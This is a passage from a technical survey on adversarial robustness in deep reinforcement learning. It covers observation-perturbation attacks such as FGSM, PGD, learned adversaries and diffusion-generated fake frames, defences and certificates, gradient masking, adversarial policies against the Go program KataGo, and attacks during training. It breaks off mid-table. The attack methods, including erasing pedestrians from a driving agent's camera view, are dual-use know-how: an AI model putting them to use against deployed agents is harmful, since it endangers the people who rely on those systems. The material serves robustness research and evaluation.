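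The adversary has to learn from its own experience, which doubles both the computation and the number of environment steps, according to Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. Atari could require even more, because the adversary would have to learn to output whole images. A variant called PA-ATLA simplifies the adversary's task by having it only pick a target action for the agent. An FGSM step then finds a perturbation that pushes the agent towards that action (*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, 2026). Unlike the original, PA-ATLA requires access to the agent's gradients.

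### Calculating the worst case without an attack

An agent trained against one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADIAL-RL, which feeds the network a range for each input, from x − ε to x + ε, instead of searching for an attack. It then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each output could take.

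For the left-or-right agent with ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Q(left) = x₁ then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and Q(right) = 0.4·x₁ + x₂ between 0.76 and 1.04. These ranges overlap by 0.14, so an attacker might be able to change the action. But Q(right) can exceed Q(left) by at most 0.06. The overlap is larger because it compares the lowest Q(left), where x₁ = 0.9, with the highest Q(right), where x₁ = 1.1, and x₁ can't have both values at once. Such bounds cover every harmful perturbation, but they can also flag a state as vulnerable when no allowed perturbation would change the action.

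For a DQN that takes action a, RADIAL-RL adds this loss:

Σ over other actions y of d(y) · max( 0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + d(y)/2 ).

Here d(y) is the amount by which a's value exceeds y's on the true observation, or zero if it doesn't. Overlap between two actions of nearly equal value adds little to the loss, since confusing them does little harm. In the example, d is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 × (0.14 + 0.05) = 0.019.

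The PPO version bounds the usual PPO loss instead, because continuous actions can't be listed and checked for overlapping ranges. For an action that turned out better than expected, it uses the lowest probability the policy could give that action under attack, and for one that turned out worse, it uses the highest.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained Atari agents with a perturbation budget of ε = 1/255 and tested them with ten-step PGD at budgets up to 5/255. At 5/255 in RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent scored 23,820, an agent trained with the smoothness penalty scored 3,350, and an ordinary DQN scored zero. Without an attack, the RADIAL agent scored 44,495, close to the ordinary DQN's 43,390. RADIAL training took 17 hours, compared with 35 for the smoothness penalty.

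They also trained agents on 200 levels of three ProcGen games, which generate levels at random, and tested them on levels they had not seen. On new levels of Fruitbot, the RADIAL agent scored 25.8 under a 5/255 attack, while an ordinary PPO agent scored 8.5. But without an attack, the RADIAL agent did worse on the training levels of Jumper, scoring 6.6 compared with the ordinary agent's 8.7.

Oikarinen and colleagues used the same bounds to test agents. At each step, they listed every action that an attacker might be able to cause and made the agent take the one with the lowest value. In RoadRunner at 1/255, the smoothness-penalty agent scored 44,300 under PGD but zero in this test, where the RADIAL agent scored 45,770. An attacker may not have been able to cause some of the listed actions, so the zero doesn't prove that a real attack would succeed, but the high score under PGD doesn't rule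 one out.

RADIAL-RL treats each step separately. Liang and colleagues illustrate what this misses with an agent that can walk home by two routes of equal value, one of which passes a bomb. Near the bomb, even a slight change of action could be fatal, but a smooth policy gives the agent no reason to avoid that route.

Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second critic to predict the return under the worst attack. Its target is

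y = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

where A(s′) contains every action that an attacker could cause in the next state. An ordinary DQN target uses the maximum over all actions. In the three-state example, the worst-attack critic would correctly value every state at zero for an agent that leaves S₁ and stays elsewhere, while the ordinary critic would value every state at 100. In practice, convex relaxation supplies a set that may be larger than the true A(s′), so the critic errs towards pessimism. It learns from the experience that the agent collects anyway, without extra environment steps.

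The agent then trains to meet its normal objective while keeping its value under the worst-attack critic high and a smoothness penalty low. The penalty is heavier in states where the best and worst actions differ most in value, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the PPO version, which adds a PPO loss that uses the worst-case action value in place of the advantage.

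Liang and colleagues tested Atari agents against perturbations of up to 3/255, using their strongest attack, a learned adversary of the PA-ATLA kind. In BankHeist, WocaR scored 754, RADIAL 508, the smoothness penalty 489 and an ordinary DQN 102. Without an attack, WocaR scored 1,220 and the ordinary DQN 1,308. WocaR took 18 hours to train, about the same as RADIAL. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it needed half as many training steps as ATLA. On Walker2d, the WocaR agent learned to lower its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect the hopping was a response to that agent's particular attacker.

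### Matching the attack to the state

All these methods use the same budget in every state. In open ground, an agent can recover from a badly wrong observation, but on a narrow bridge the same attack may make crossing impossible. The reward-preserving attacks that Schott and colleagues proposed in 2026 therefore vary in strength and leave the agent a set fraction α of what it stands to lose:

Q(s, a) under the attack ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ].

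All three values assume that the agent has adapted as well as possible to its conditions. If a state is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, then α = 0.6 allows only attacks under which the agent can still achieve at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. An α near 1 allows only mild attacks.

Nobody knows the best policy for a deep network, so the method uses an older, slowly updated copy of the agent. A critic predicts how much reward this copy would get under attacks of different sizes. In each state, the program checks 40 sizes, finds the largest that meets the condition, and draws the attack's size at random from a distribution based on that maximum. The usual input gradient gives the attack's direction.

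Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a trained HalfCheetah agent for 30 million steps. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size performed well against that size but not against much smaller or larger ones. Training against random sizes protected agents against a wider range of attacks. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better than both at every attack size and also scored higher without an attack. This method requires two more critics, which must keep learning alongside the agent.

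This evidence comes from one task, with three training runs per setting. The main comparison also used the same gradient attack in training and testing, so it is better evidence about attacks of a different strength than about attacks of a different kind.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with those from 2020 to 2022. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (November 2026) uses SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR as its robust agents. *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), a shared library and benchmark, includes ATLA combined with the smoothness penalty.

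Newer tests of the older methods don't clearly show which protects best. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports that WocaR scored 3,629 on Hopper without an attack and 1,171 under the strongest of six attacks, with a standard deviation of 1,013. The score under attack is below the 1,772 that ATLA with memory and the penalty reached in 2021. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the scores don't show that ATLA is better, but they also give no evidence that WocaR, which takes less computation, protects more on this task.

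Combining methods has also helped teams of agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* adds the smoothness penalty to practice attacks from a frozen network. The penalty stays off for the first 5 per cent of training so that the agents can learn the task. The final policy is the version that does best under attack, not the one with the highest normal reward. With four agents on an 8 × 8 grid, these changes raised the success rate under the worst attack from 2.5 to 59.2 per cent. Adding a term that rewards the policy for choosing the same action when random noise is added raised it to 77.5 per cent. Success without an attack stayed within about one percentage point of the original 95.8 per cent.

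The true worst case is probably lower. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.20 brought the ordinary policy down to 2.5 per cent, but PGD with the same budget and five random restarts left it at 72.5 per cent. The perturbation that FGSM found was also available to PGD, so PGD clearly missed much more harmful perturbations than those it found, and it may have done the same with the protected agents.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

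Testing gives only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case reward, which may be lower than any reward observed. A certificate proves a lower bound, which holds against every attacker with a stated budget.

The simplest certificates cover one action at a time and suit agents with a short list of actions. If the bounds show that the preferred action still scores highest under every perturbation within the budget, no attack within that budget can change it. At a budget of 1/255, Oikarinen and colleagues certified all the smoothness-penalty agent's actions in Pong, but only 60 per cent in RoadRunner. The RADIAL agent reached 89 per cent in Pong and 99 per cent in RoadRunner. Certifying 99 per cent of actions does not guarantee 99 per cent of the reward, because a single changed action can take the agent into states where nothing has been certified.

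Certificates for the total reward usually require adding random noise to every observation before the agent acts on it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the agent receives much the same mix of observations with or without the attack. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and a total budget ε, the total variation distance between the two mixes is at most

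2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = σ this is 0.38. Suppose that an episode always scores between 0 and 100 and that the agent, acting with the noise, averages 80 without an attack. Its average under attack can then be no lower than about 80 − 38 = 42. With ε = 2σ, the guarantee drops to about 12.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* turns this idea into an optimisation problem that accounts for the spread of the returns. The method estimates averages from simulated episodes, so its guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence rather than certainty. In tests on two simple control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed rewards, especially with large budgets, but too much caution lowered the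 guarantee.

These budgets are much smaller than those in the attack tests. The certificate limits the attacker's total change over an episode and assumes that all of it falls on the first observation. The Hopper attacker could change each of 11 numbers by 0.075 at every step, for a total of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9, over 1,000 steps. The guarantee in the example above would reach zero at a total of about 0.13 with σ = 0.05, the noise level in one of the certification experiments.

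More noise would extend the guarantee, but it makes the task harder. In the path-finding experiments, adding noise with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate to about 65 per cent even without an attack. The developer therefore deployed the policy without the noise, and the certificate does not apply to that version.

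## Why can an agent that resists one attack still fail against another?

An agent can withstand one attack and fail against another for three reasons. It may have learned to counter only the attack used in its training. Its gradients may steer the attack used in the test away from harmful inputs that still exist. Finally, the new attack may be larger than those in training, or of a different kind.

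### Overfitting to the practice attack

An agent can learn to beat an attacker that never changes without becoming any more robust. The left-or-right agent shows how. At the true observation (1.0, 0.5), left is worth 1.0 and right 0.9, and FGSM makes the agent go right by showing it (0.9, 0.6). Suppose that training on this one false observation changes the network to

Q(left) = 0.4·x₁ + 0.6 and Q(right) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6.

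At the true observation, the values are still 1.0 and 0.9. At (0.9, 0.6) they are 0.96 and 0.90, so the agent goes left and the old attack fails. But at (1.1, 0.6) they are 1.04 and 1.10, so the agent goes right. FGSM can still move the gap between the actions by 0.16, as before, but it must now raise x₁ instead of lowering it. Recomputing the attack gives the new direction immediately, while a fixed attacker keeps lowering x₁ and fails.

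A learned adversary becomes outdated in the same way. It trains against a frozen agent, whose behaviour is part of the adversary's environment. When the agent changes, that environment changes too, but the adversary's policy is still fitted to the old one.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in two-player games between simulated robots. The attacker controlled the opponent and could change what the agent saw only by moving the opponent's body. The agents had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent and used PPO to train an adversary against it for 20 million time steps, with black-box access to the agent's actions.

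In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversary won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the same adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success.

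Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against this adversary, whose win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But new adversaries trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had originally. They tripped the runner up instead of confusing it. They also beat the original runner, which suggests that it already had this weakness and that the first adversary had won without exploiting it.

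A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play a normal blocker. Even when training mixed the two opponents, the normal blocker won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 per cent against the original runner. Gleave and colleagues still saw some promise in the method, because the retrained runner forced the attacker to make physical contact. More rounds of training might remove more weaknesses.

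### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Researchers later tried this in Go, where programs play far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, although amateur players could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe from capture.

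KataGo's developer responded by adding hand-written positions of this kind to the training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the new version never lost to the original adversary. When they trained that adversary further, using 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. A different adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

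Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones.

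The nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to attack, but the final version was still vulnerable. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits. At 512 visits, a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, whereas the original adversary had won 97 per cent against the undefended KataGo. The last adversary in the series, which trained for longer, won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits.

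Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. They differed in its size, its position and the stones inside it, and a human player would find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. Its network design doesn't seem to be the cause, because a Go program built on a transformer, a different type of network, lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained adversary. More rounds of adversarial training might help, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

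Retraining the adversary also works less well outside zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players can do well, an adversary rewarded for the agent's failures can ruin the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this in a coin-collecting game. The adversary collected no coins, every agent it faced scored zero, and ordinary adversarial training failed. A corrected method that keeps the adversary from sabotaging itself produced agents that scored well against two types of attack.

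### When gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when a network's input gradients don't lead an attack to the harmful inputs within its allowed range. Suppose an agent should go left, but goes right whenever Q(right) exceeds Q(left). It reads a single number, which the attacker can change by up to 0.1. At the true reading, Q(right) is 0.10 below Q(left). Following the gradient means raising the reading, which narrows the gap to 0.05 after an increase of 0.01, but raising it further widens the gap. Lowering the reading also widens the gap at first, but by the time the reading is 0.1 lower, Q(right) is 0.05 above Q(left).

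The gradient at the true reading points upwards, so FGSM raises the reading by 0.1 and fails, while PGD raises it in small steps and gets stuck just above the true reading. A tester who relied on either attack would conclude that the agent was robust. A search from several random starting points would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. One classifier, trained on FGSM attacks with a budget of 16/255, correctly labelled 71 per cent of unaltered images and 88.5 per cent of images attacked with FGSM. FGSM raised accuracy, so it was clearly not finding the worst case, and PGD with the same budget reduced accuracy to zero. The loss rose sharply and then quickly fell as Gomes moved away from an image in the direction of the gradient.

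Training against one-step attacks encourages a network to misdirect its gradient, because any change that makes the single step fail is favoured, even if the harmful inputs remain. The outcome can vary between runs of the same method. At a budget of 8/255, one classifier trained with the one-step attack FGSM kept 27.5 per cent accuracy under the multi-step attack PGD, close to the 29.5 per cent of a PGD-trained classifier. In another FGSM training run, accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

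Gomes uses several warning signs, most of them from earlier work:

- A one-step attack does much less damage than a many-step attack.
- An attack that uses no gradients does more damage than one that does.
- A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy.
- Some accuracy remains even when the attack has no size limit and could turn every image plain grey.

No single test is enough. One classifier, trained with a limit on the size of each parameter update, kept 11.5 per cent accuracy under PGD and 41 per cent under a gradient-free attack, so it passed the second test. But it kept 54 per cent under FGSM, which is the first warning sign, and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced its accuracy to zero.

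Some defences, such as defensive distillation, rely on masking by design. In distillation, a network learns to copy another network's output probabilities, which makes its own output smoother. Schott and colleagues note that researchers have also applied distillation to agents, and that it still leaves networks vulnerable to strong attacks, including ones that don't use gradients.

### Masking caused by reinforcement learning

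Reinforcement learning can itself produce masked gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers both in the ordinary way, with the correct labels, and by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the network guessed a label, half the time at random, and received a reward of 1 if it was right. The task was still classification, so a guess had no effect on the next image.

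The table gives their percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's APGD-CE and APGD-T are stronger versions of PGD, and Square changes random square patches without using gradients. For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues computed the PGD perturbations on an ordinary classifier and applied them to the others.

| Training | PGD | Transfer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
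| Reinforcement learning | 55.8 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 5.0 | 9.5 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 48.6 | 30.9 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 32.4 |

Under PGD, the classifier trained by reinforcement learning was about 56 per cent accurate, compared with 5 per cent for the ordinary classifier. Under APGD-CE, a stronger attack, the figures were 16.7 and 15.4 per cent. The ordinary classifier scored higher under the stronger attack, so the two tests presumably used different perturbation budgets, and only accuracies under the same attack can safely be compared. The clearest sign of gradient masking is the transfer test, where perturbations made for another network cut the accuracy of the classifier trained by reinforcement learning to 8.3 per cent, so there were harmful perturbations that PGD had failed to find.

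Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the path that PGD took. On the ordinary classifier, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the other classifier the figure was around −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. They show how this shortens the distance an attack covers. For T steps of equal length α, with an average cosine of c between pairs of steps,

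distance² = α² · T · [ 1 + (T − 1) · c ].

The PGD test used 250 steps of length 0.3 and allowed a total distance of 7. Steps in the same direction would reach that limit after 24. If every step were at right angles to all the others, the attack would end only 4.7 from the original image after all 250, and steps that partly cancelled out would end closer still. The gradients were also about a sixth as large, so each step raised the loss by less.

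Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training still gave higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, at 36.3 per cent against 24.9 under APGD-CE and 35.4 against 21.8 under APGD-T. The combination also did better in the transfer and Square tests, which don't use the target's gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the whole improvement. Testing with PGD alone would have given the wrong ranking, because the combination scored below reinforcement learning without adversarial training under that attack. The gain was smaller on harder image sets under some of the attacks, and training by reinforcement learning took about 15 times as long.

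Many agents learn from the same kind of policy gradient, so PGD may overstate their robustness too, but this experiment did not test that. There is some direct evidence from the path-finding agents, where PGD missed harmful perturbations that a single FGSM step found.

### Attacks that training did not cover

Adversarial training for Atari agents usually uses changes of about 1/255 per pixel. Rotating the picture by a degree or two is barely noticeable to a person, but it changes many pixels by much more. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) applied such changes, which required no knowledge of the agent, to ordinary agents, agents trained with the smoothness penalty, and RADIAL agents. The table gives the share of the achievable score that each agent lost, where 1 means complete failure.

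| Change to the picture | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: penalty | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: penalty | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
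| Rotation (1.4° and 3°) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adversarial training offered almost no protection here, except for the smoothness penalty's success against blur in BankHeist. Korkmaz goes further and concludes from a separate test, which used changes of varying strength, that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. In that test, raising the brightness setting by anything from 3.1 to 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. The table can't show this difference because nearly every agent in it failed completely.

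One possible explanation is that adversarial training shifts an agent's sensitivity from one kind of perturbation to another. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) computed the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action. These were more like fine-grained noise for ordinary agents, while for agents trained with the smoothness penalty they were concentrated in smoother, larger-scale patterns. A change in brightness is an extreme case of such a pattern.

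An attacker can also change what the picture shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The attack, SHIFT, trains this model on normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the last few frames and actions. During the attack, the gradient of the agent's Q-function steers each frame towards one that provokes a bad action, and a second network keeps it realistic. In a driving simulator, SHIFT removed pedestrians from a crossing in the car's camera image.

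One version, SHIFT-O, bases each false frame on what has actually happened. The other, SHIFT-I, bases it on the false frames already shown, so the agent sees a consistent but imaginary sequence of events. The table gives average scores when SHIFT-O attacks every frame. Without an attack, the ordinary agent scored 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Driving |
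|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Smoothness penalty | −21.0 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| WocaR | −21.0 | 20.2 | 5.2 |

The two defences helped considerably in Freeway, but not in Pong or the driving simulator. In Pong, attacking only a quarter of the frames still held all three agents to scores of −20.8 or below.

Sun and colleagues also attacked DP-DQN, a defence that uses a diffusion model of its own to clean up observations. In Freeway, it scored 30.0 under PGD with a budget of 1/255 and still scored 29.0 with 15/255. SHIFT-O reduced the score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. The PGD noise didn't move the cars in the picture at either budget, and the defence could remove it.

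SHIFT needs a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defences, sees the true state at every step and can replace whole frames in real time. The attack can also be detectable, since objects may vanish abruptly under SHIFT-O and a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I. Some of its successes are not failures of training. If the image contains no trace of a pedestrian, driving on may be the right response to that image, and the car would need another sensor or a memory of earlier frames to detect the pedestrian.

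Other attacks don't tamper with the agent's observations. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who controls a neutral third party in a game with several participants. PATROL, a defence built for contests between two opponents, doesn't apply there, and a defence that adds noise to observations had no effect.

### Is it fair to test a defence outside its threat model?

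A threat model defines what the attacker can do, including the budget. Developers can reasonably reply to Korkmaz and to Sun and colleagues that no defence is guaranteed to work outside its stated threat model. If an agent was trained to withstand changes of 1/255, its failure on a rotated picture does not contradict that guarantee. Every defence needs some limit on the attacker, as the three-state example showed.

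However, the reply doesn't cover failures inside the threat model. The new adversaries in Go and in the running game obeyed the same rules as the old ones, and masked classifiers failed within the budget they had trained for. In the 2021 study, Korkmaz also found perturbations smaller than 1/255 that changed the actions of agents trained with the smoothness penalty for a budget of 1/255. This presumably happened in states that certificates did not cover, and RoadRunner had many such states for this method.

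The reply is also weak when the threat model doesn't describe a plausible attacker. Researchers use a per-pixel budget largely because it is easy to compute with. Someone who can write to an agent's input has no reason to limit each pixel change to 1/255, and other road users can't alter individual pixels but can move in front of the camera. If adversarial training makes an agent more sensitive to brightness, that is a problem for anyone who deploys it, even if the threat model excludes brightness changes.

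### What a sound evaluation requires

The most important test is to train new adversaries against the finished agent, with its parameters frozen and all its defences on. Testing with the attacks used in training can show whether the agent learned from them, but not how it will fare against an attacker who adapts. Some adversaries should be trained from scratch, because training that continues from an old attack may only find variations of it. In Go, the adversary that found the two-stone weakness was trained from an early version of an adversary that did not yet use the ring attack.

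Testers should also vary the attack's goal and timing. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of their environment. Across 20 robot-control tasks, they targeted the agents' choice of action, value estimates and internal picture of the world, using both one-step and many-step attacks. Attacks on the value estimates or the internal picture could do as much damage as attacks on the actions, so testing only the latter would have missed serious weaknesses. Early or frequent attacks were especially harmful. Defences that compressed, smoothed or added noise to the input images helped little once the attacker took them into account.

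To detect gradient masking, an evaluation needs many-step attacks with random restarts, a gradient-free attack, and perturbations transferred from a separately trained agent. It should report each agent's lowest score across these attacks, because an average could obscure the damage done by the strongest one. It should also run the same tests on an ordinary agent, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation, to show whether the defence has made anything worse.

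Finally, researchers should report how much computation the attack required. Tseng and colleagues measured the computation needed to train each adversary and how its success changed as KataGo searched more deeply. One adversary's win rate fell steeply between 512 and 4,096 visits, so a developer can see how much protection extra search would give against that attack.

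## When does an attack during training strengthen an agent, and when does it stop it learning?

An outsider who perturbs an agent's observations during training may strengthen it, as a developer's practice attacks are meant to. In the main experiments on this question, DQN agents recovered and became more resistant to FGSM attacks when an attacker perturbed 20 or 40 per cent of their observations, but they did not recover at 80 or 100 per cent. A later paper put the limit at 50 per cent, but neither its argument nor its experiments establish that figure.

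### Recovery under partial attack

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents to play Breakout and Pong. Their attacker sits between the game and the agent and can change the pixels but not the score. It reads the Q-network's current weights, so it can recompute the input gradient as the agent learns. It does not need to know the reward function, the rules of the game or how the agent explores, but it must alter each observation before the agent receives it, for example by predicting the next frame or delaying it.

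The attacker applied FGSM to each observation with a fixed probability p and a perturbation budget of 0.004 (about 1/255), aiming to make the agent take any action other than the one it preferred. The attacks began only when the agent's average score was at or close to its best.

With p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the score fell fairly steadily and then recovered. With p = 0.8 and p = 1.0, the agents did not recover before the experiments ended, though they might have with longer training. Behzadan and Munir then tested the policies with no attacker present. The agents that had recovered played almost as well as the original ones, and the others played much worse.

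When FGSM perturbed every test frame, agents trained under attack did better than agents trained without attacks. But the test used the same one-step attack and the same budget as the training, so an agent that had only learned to misdirect FGSM could also have done well. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent in 2020 with attacks on half of its frames, and it got the lowest possible score under ten-step PGD.

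The attack can teach the agent because the rewards still come from the true state. In the left-or-right example, FGSM changes the agent's observation to (0.9, 0.6), where it values left at 0.90 and right at 0.96. The agent goes right and receives 0.9, which is what right is worth in the true state, so it lowers its estimate for right. Once it tries left on the same false observation, its estimate for left rises towards 1.0, and it has learned the correct action for a perturbed input.

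Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent begins to recover when its replay memory holds enough attacked experience for the random training batches to represent the attack properly. That may explain why the score falls before it rises, but it can't explain why some agents never recovered. Those agents had every observation perturbed, which fills the memory with attacked experience fastest. The loss of clean experience or the agent's worsening play must also matter.

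### Does the way an agent explores matter?

Behzadan and Munir ran each experiment with two methods of exploration. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent makes a random move with probability ε, which decreases as training goes on. (This ε is not an attack budget.) The other method, NoisyNet, adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much to add.

At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the ε-greedy agents' scores fell less, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner. The ε-greedy agents also did better in every test under attack. Behzadan and Munir think this may be because the ε-greedy agents took longer to reach their low point and so saw a wider variety of perturbed states. They left testing this explanation to later work.

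NoisyNet did better in their next paper on the subject, *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018). The paper compared the two methods on three other Atari set-ups, listed as Enduro, Assault and "Blackout", with a budget of 1/255. NoisyNet agents lost less of their score to both white-box and black-box attacks on the finished policy. They also held up better against a black-box attack during training, which hardly affected them in Assault.

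The two papers used different training attacks. The 2018 attacker could not read the agent's weights, so it trained a replica and computed perturbations on that. Random noise in the target's weights plausibly makes such perturbations transfer less well, but would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who can read the weights. This difference doesn't explain why the papers' results also conflict for white-box attacks on finished policies. Neither method has a clear advantage, given so few games and only two models per method and game in the 2018 study.

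### The argument for one half

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, tried to derive the limit. Their argument concerns the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target a DQN learns from and its current estimate. Suppose that a share p of the stored experiences starting from observation s are attacked. In simplified form, the expected error is

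p · [ r̃ + γV(s̃′) ] + (1 − p) · [ r + γV(s′) ] − V(s),

where r̃ and s̃′ are the reward and next observation in an attacked experience, and r and s′ those in a clean one. The attack therefore shifts the average target by p times the difference between the two brackets.

Behzadan and Hsu argue that this bias shrinks during training only if the probability of drawing a clean experience keeps rising. They say that, with uniform sampling and an attacker who wants the agent to take any wrong action, this condition reduces to clean experiences being more likely than attacked ones, or p < 0.5.

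The second condition does not follow from the first, because a share can rise without reaching one half or stay above one half without rising. In the paper's experiments, the attack begins after the agent has converged, when the memory contains only clean experience. At any attack rate, the overall clean share can then only fall until it settles at about 1 − p, yet agents recovered at rates of 0.2 and 0.4.

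The bias also has no special threshold at one half. Suppose that left is worth 1.0 and right 0.9, and that attacked experiences make left look worse by an amount d without affecting right. If a fraction p of experiences are attacked, the agent's estimate for left settles at 1 − p·d, and it switches to right when p exceeds 0.1/d. This limit is 0.2 if d = 0.5, and 0.8 if d = 0.125. It is one half only if d = 0.2, twice the gap between the actions. A DQN's squared loss pulls its estimate towards the mean of its targets, so a majority of clean data doesn't protect it as it could protect a learner that took the median.

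The assumption of uniform sampling is also doubtful, because the settings listed for the paper's agents include prioritised replay, which draws experiences with large errors more often. If attacked experiences tend to have larger errors, they make up a larger share of the training batches than of the replay memory.

The other is that the attacker always succeeds. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), an earlier paper by Behzadan and Munir, measured how often FGSM could make a DQN take a randomly chosen wrong action. With a fixed budget, the success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. If FGSM worked 60 per cent of the time, an attacker who perturbed 80 per cent of observations would cause a wrong action on only 48 per cent of all observations.

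### How much clean experience remains

Behzadan and Hsu used CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, to test the same four attack rates as the 2017 experiments. The agents recovered quickly at 0.2 and 0.4 but did not recover at 0.8 or 1.0 within the time observed. Behzadan and Hsu tested no rate between 0.4 and 0.8, so the results fit either a limit somewhere in that range or a gradual slowing of recovery with no sharp limit.

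At the two highest rates, the score rose briefly before it collapsed. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the rise to clean experience left over from before the attack, which would be gone after about 50,000 steps because the memory holds 50,000 experiences. But at a rate of 0.8, the agent keeps adding new clean experience, so even after the old experience is gone, the memory still holds about 10,000 experiences in which the agent acted on a true observation.

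Each experience also contains the next observation, which the attacker may have falsified independently. The table shows the expected contents of the memory once every experience in it has been replaced, first counting only the observation the agent acted on, then requiring both observations to be clean.

| Attack rate | Acted on a clean observation | Both observations clean | Agent recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
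| 0.2 | 40,000 | 32,000 | Yes |
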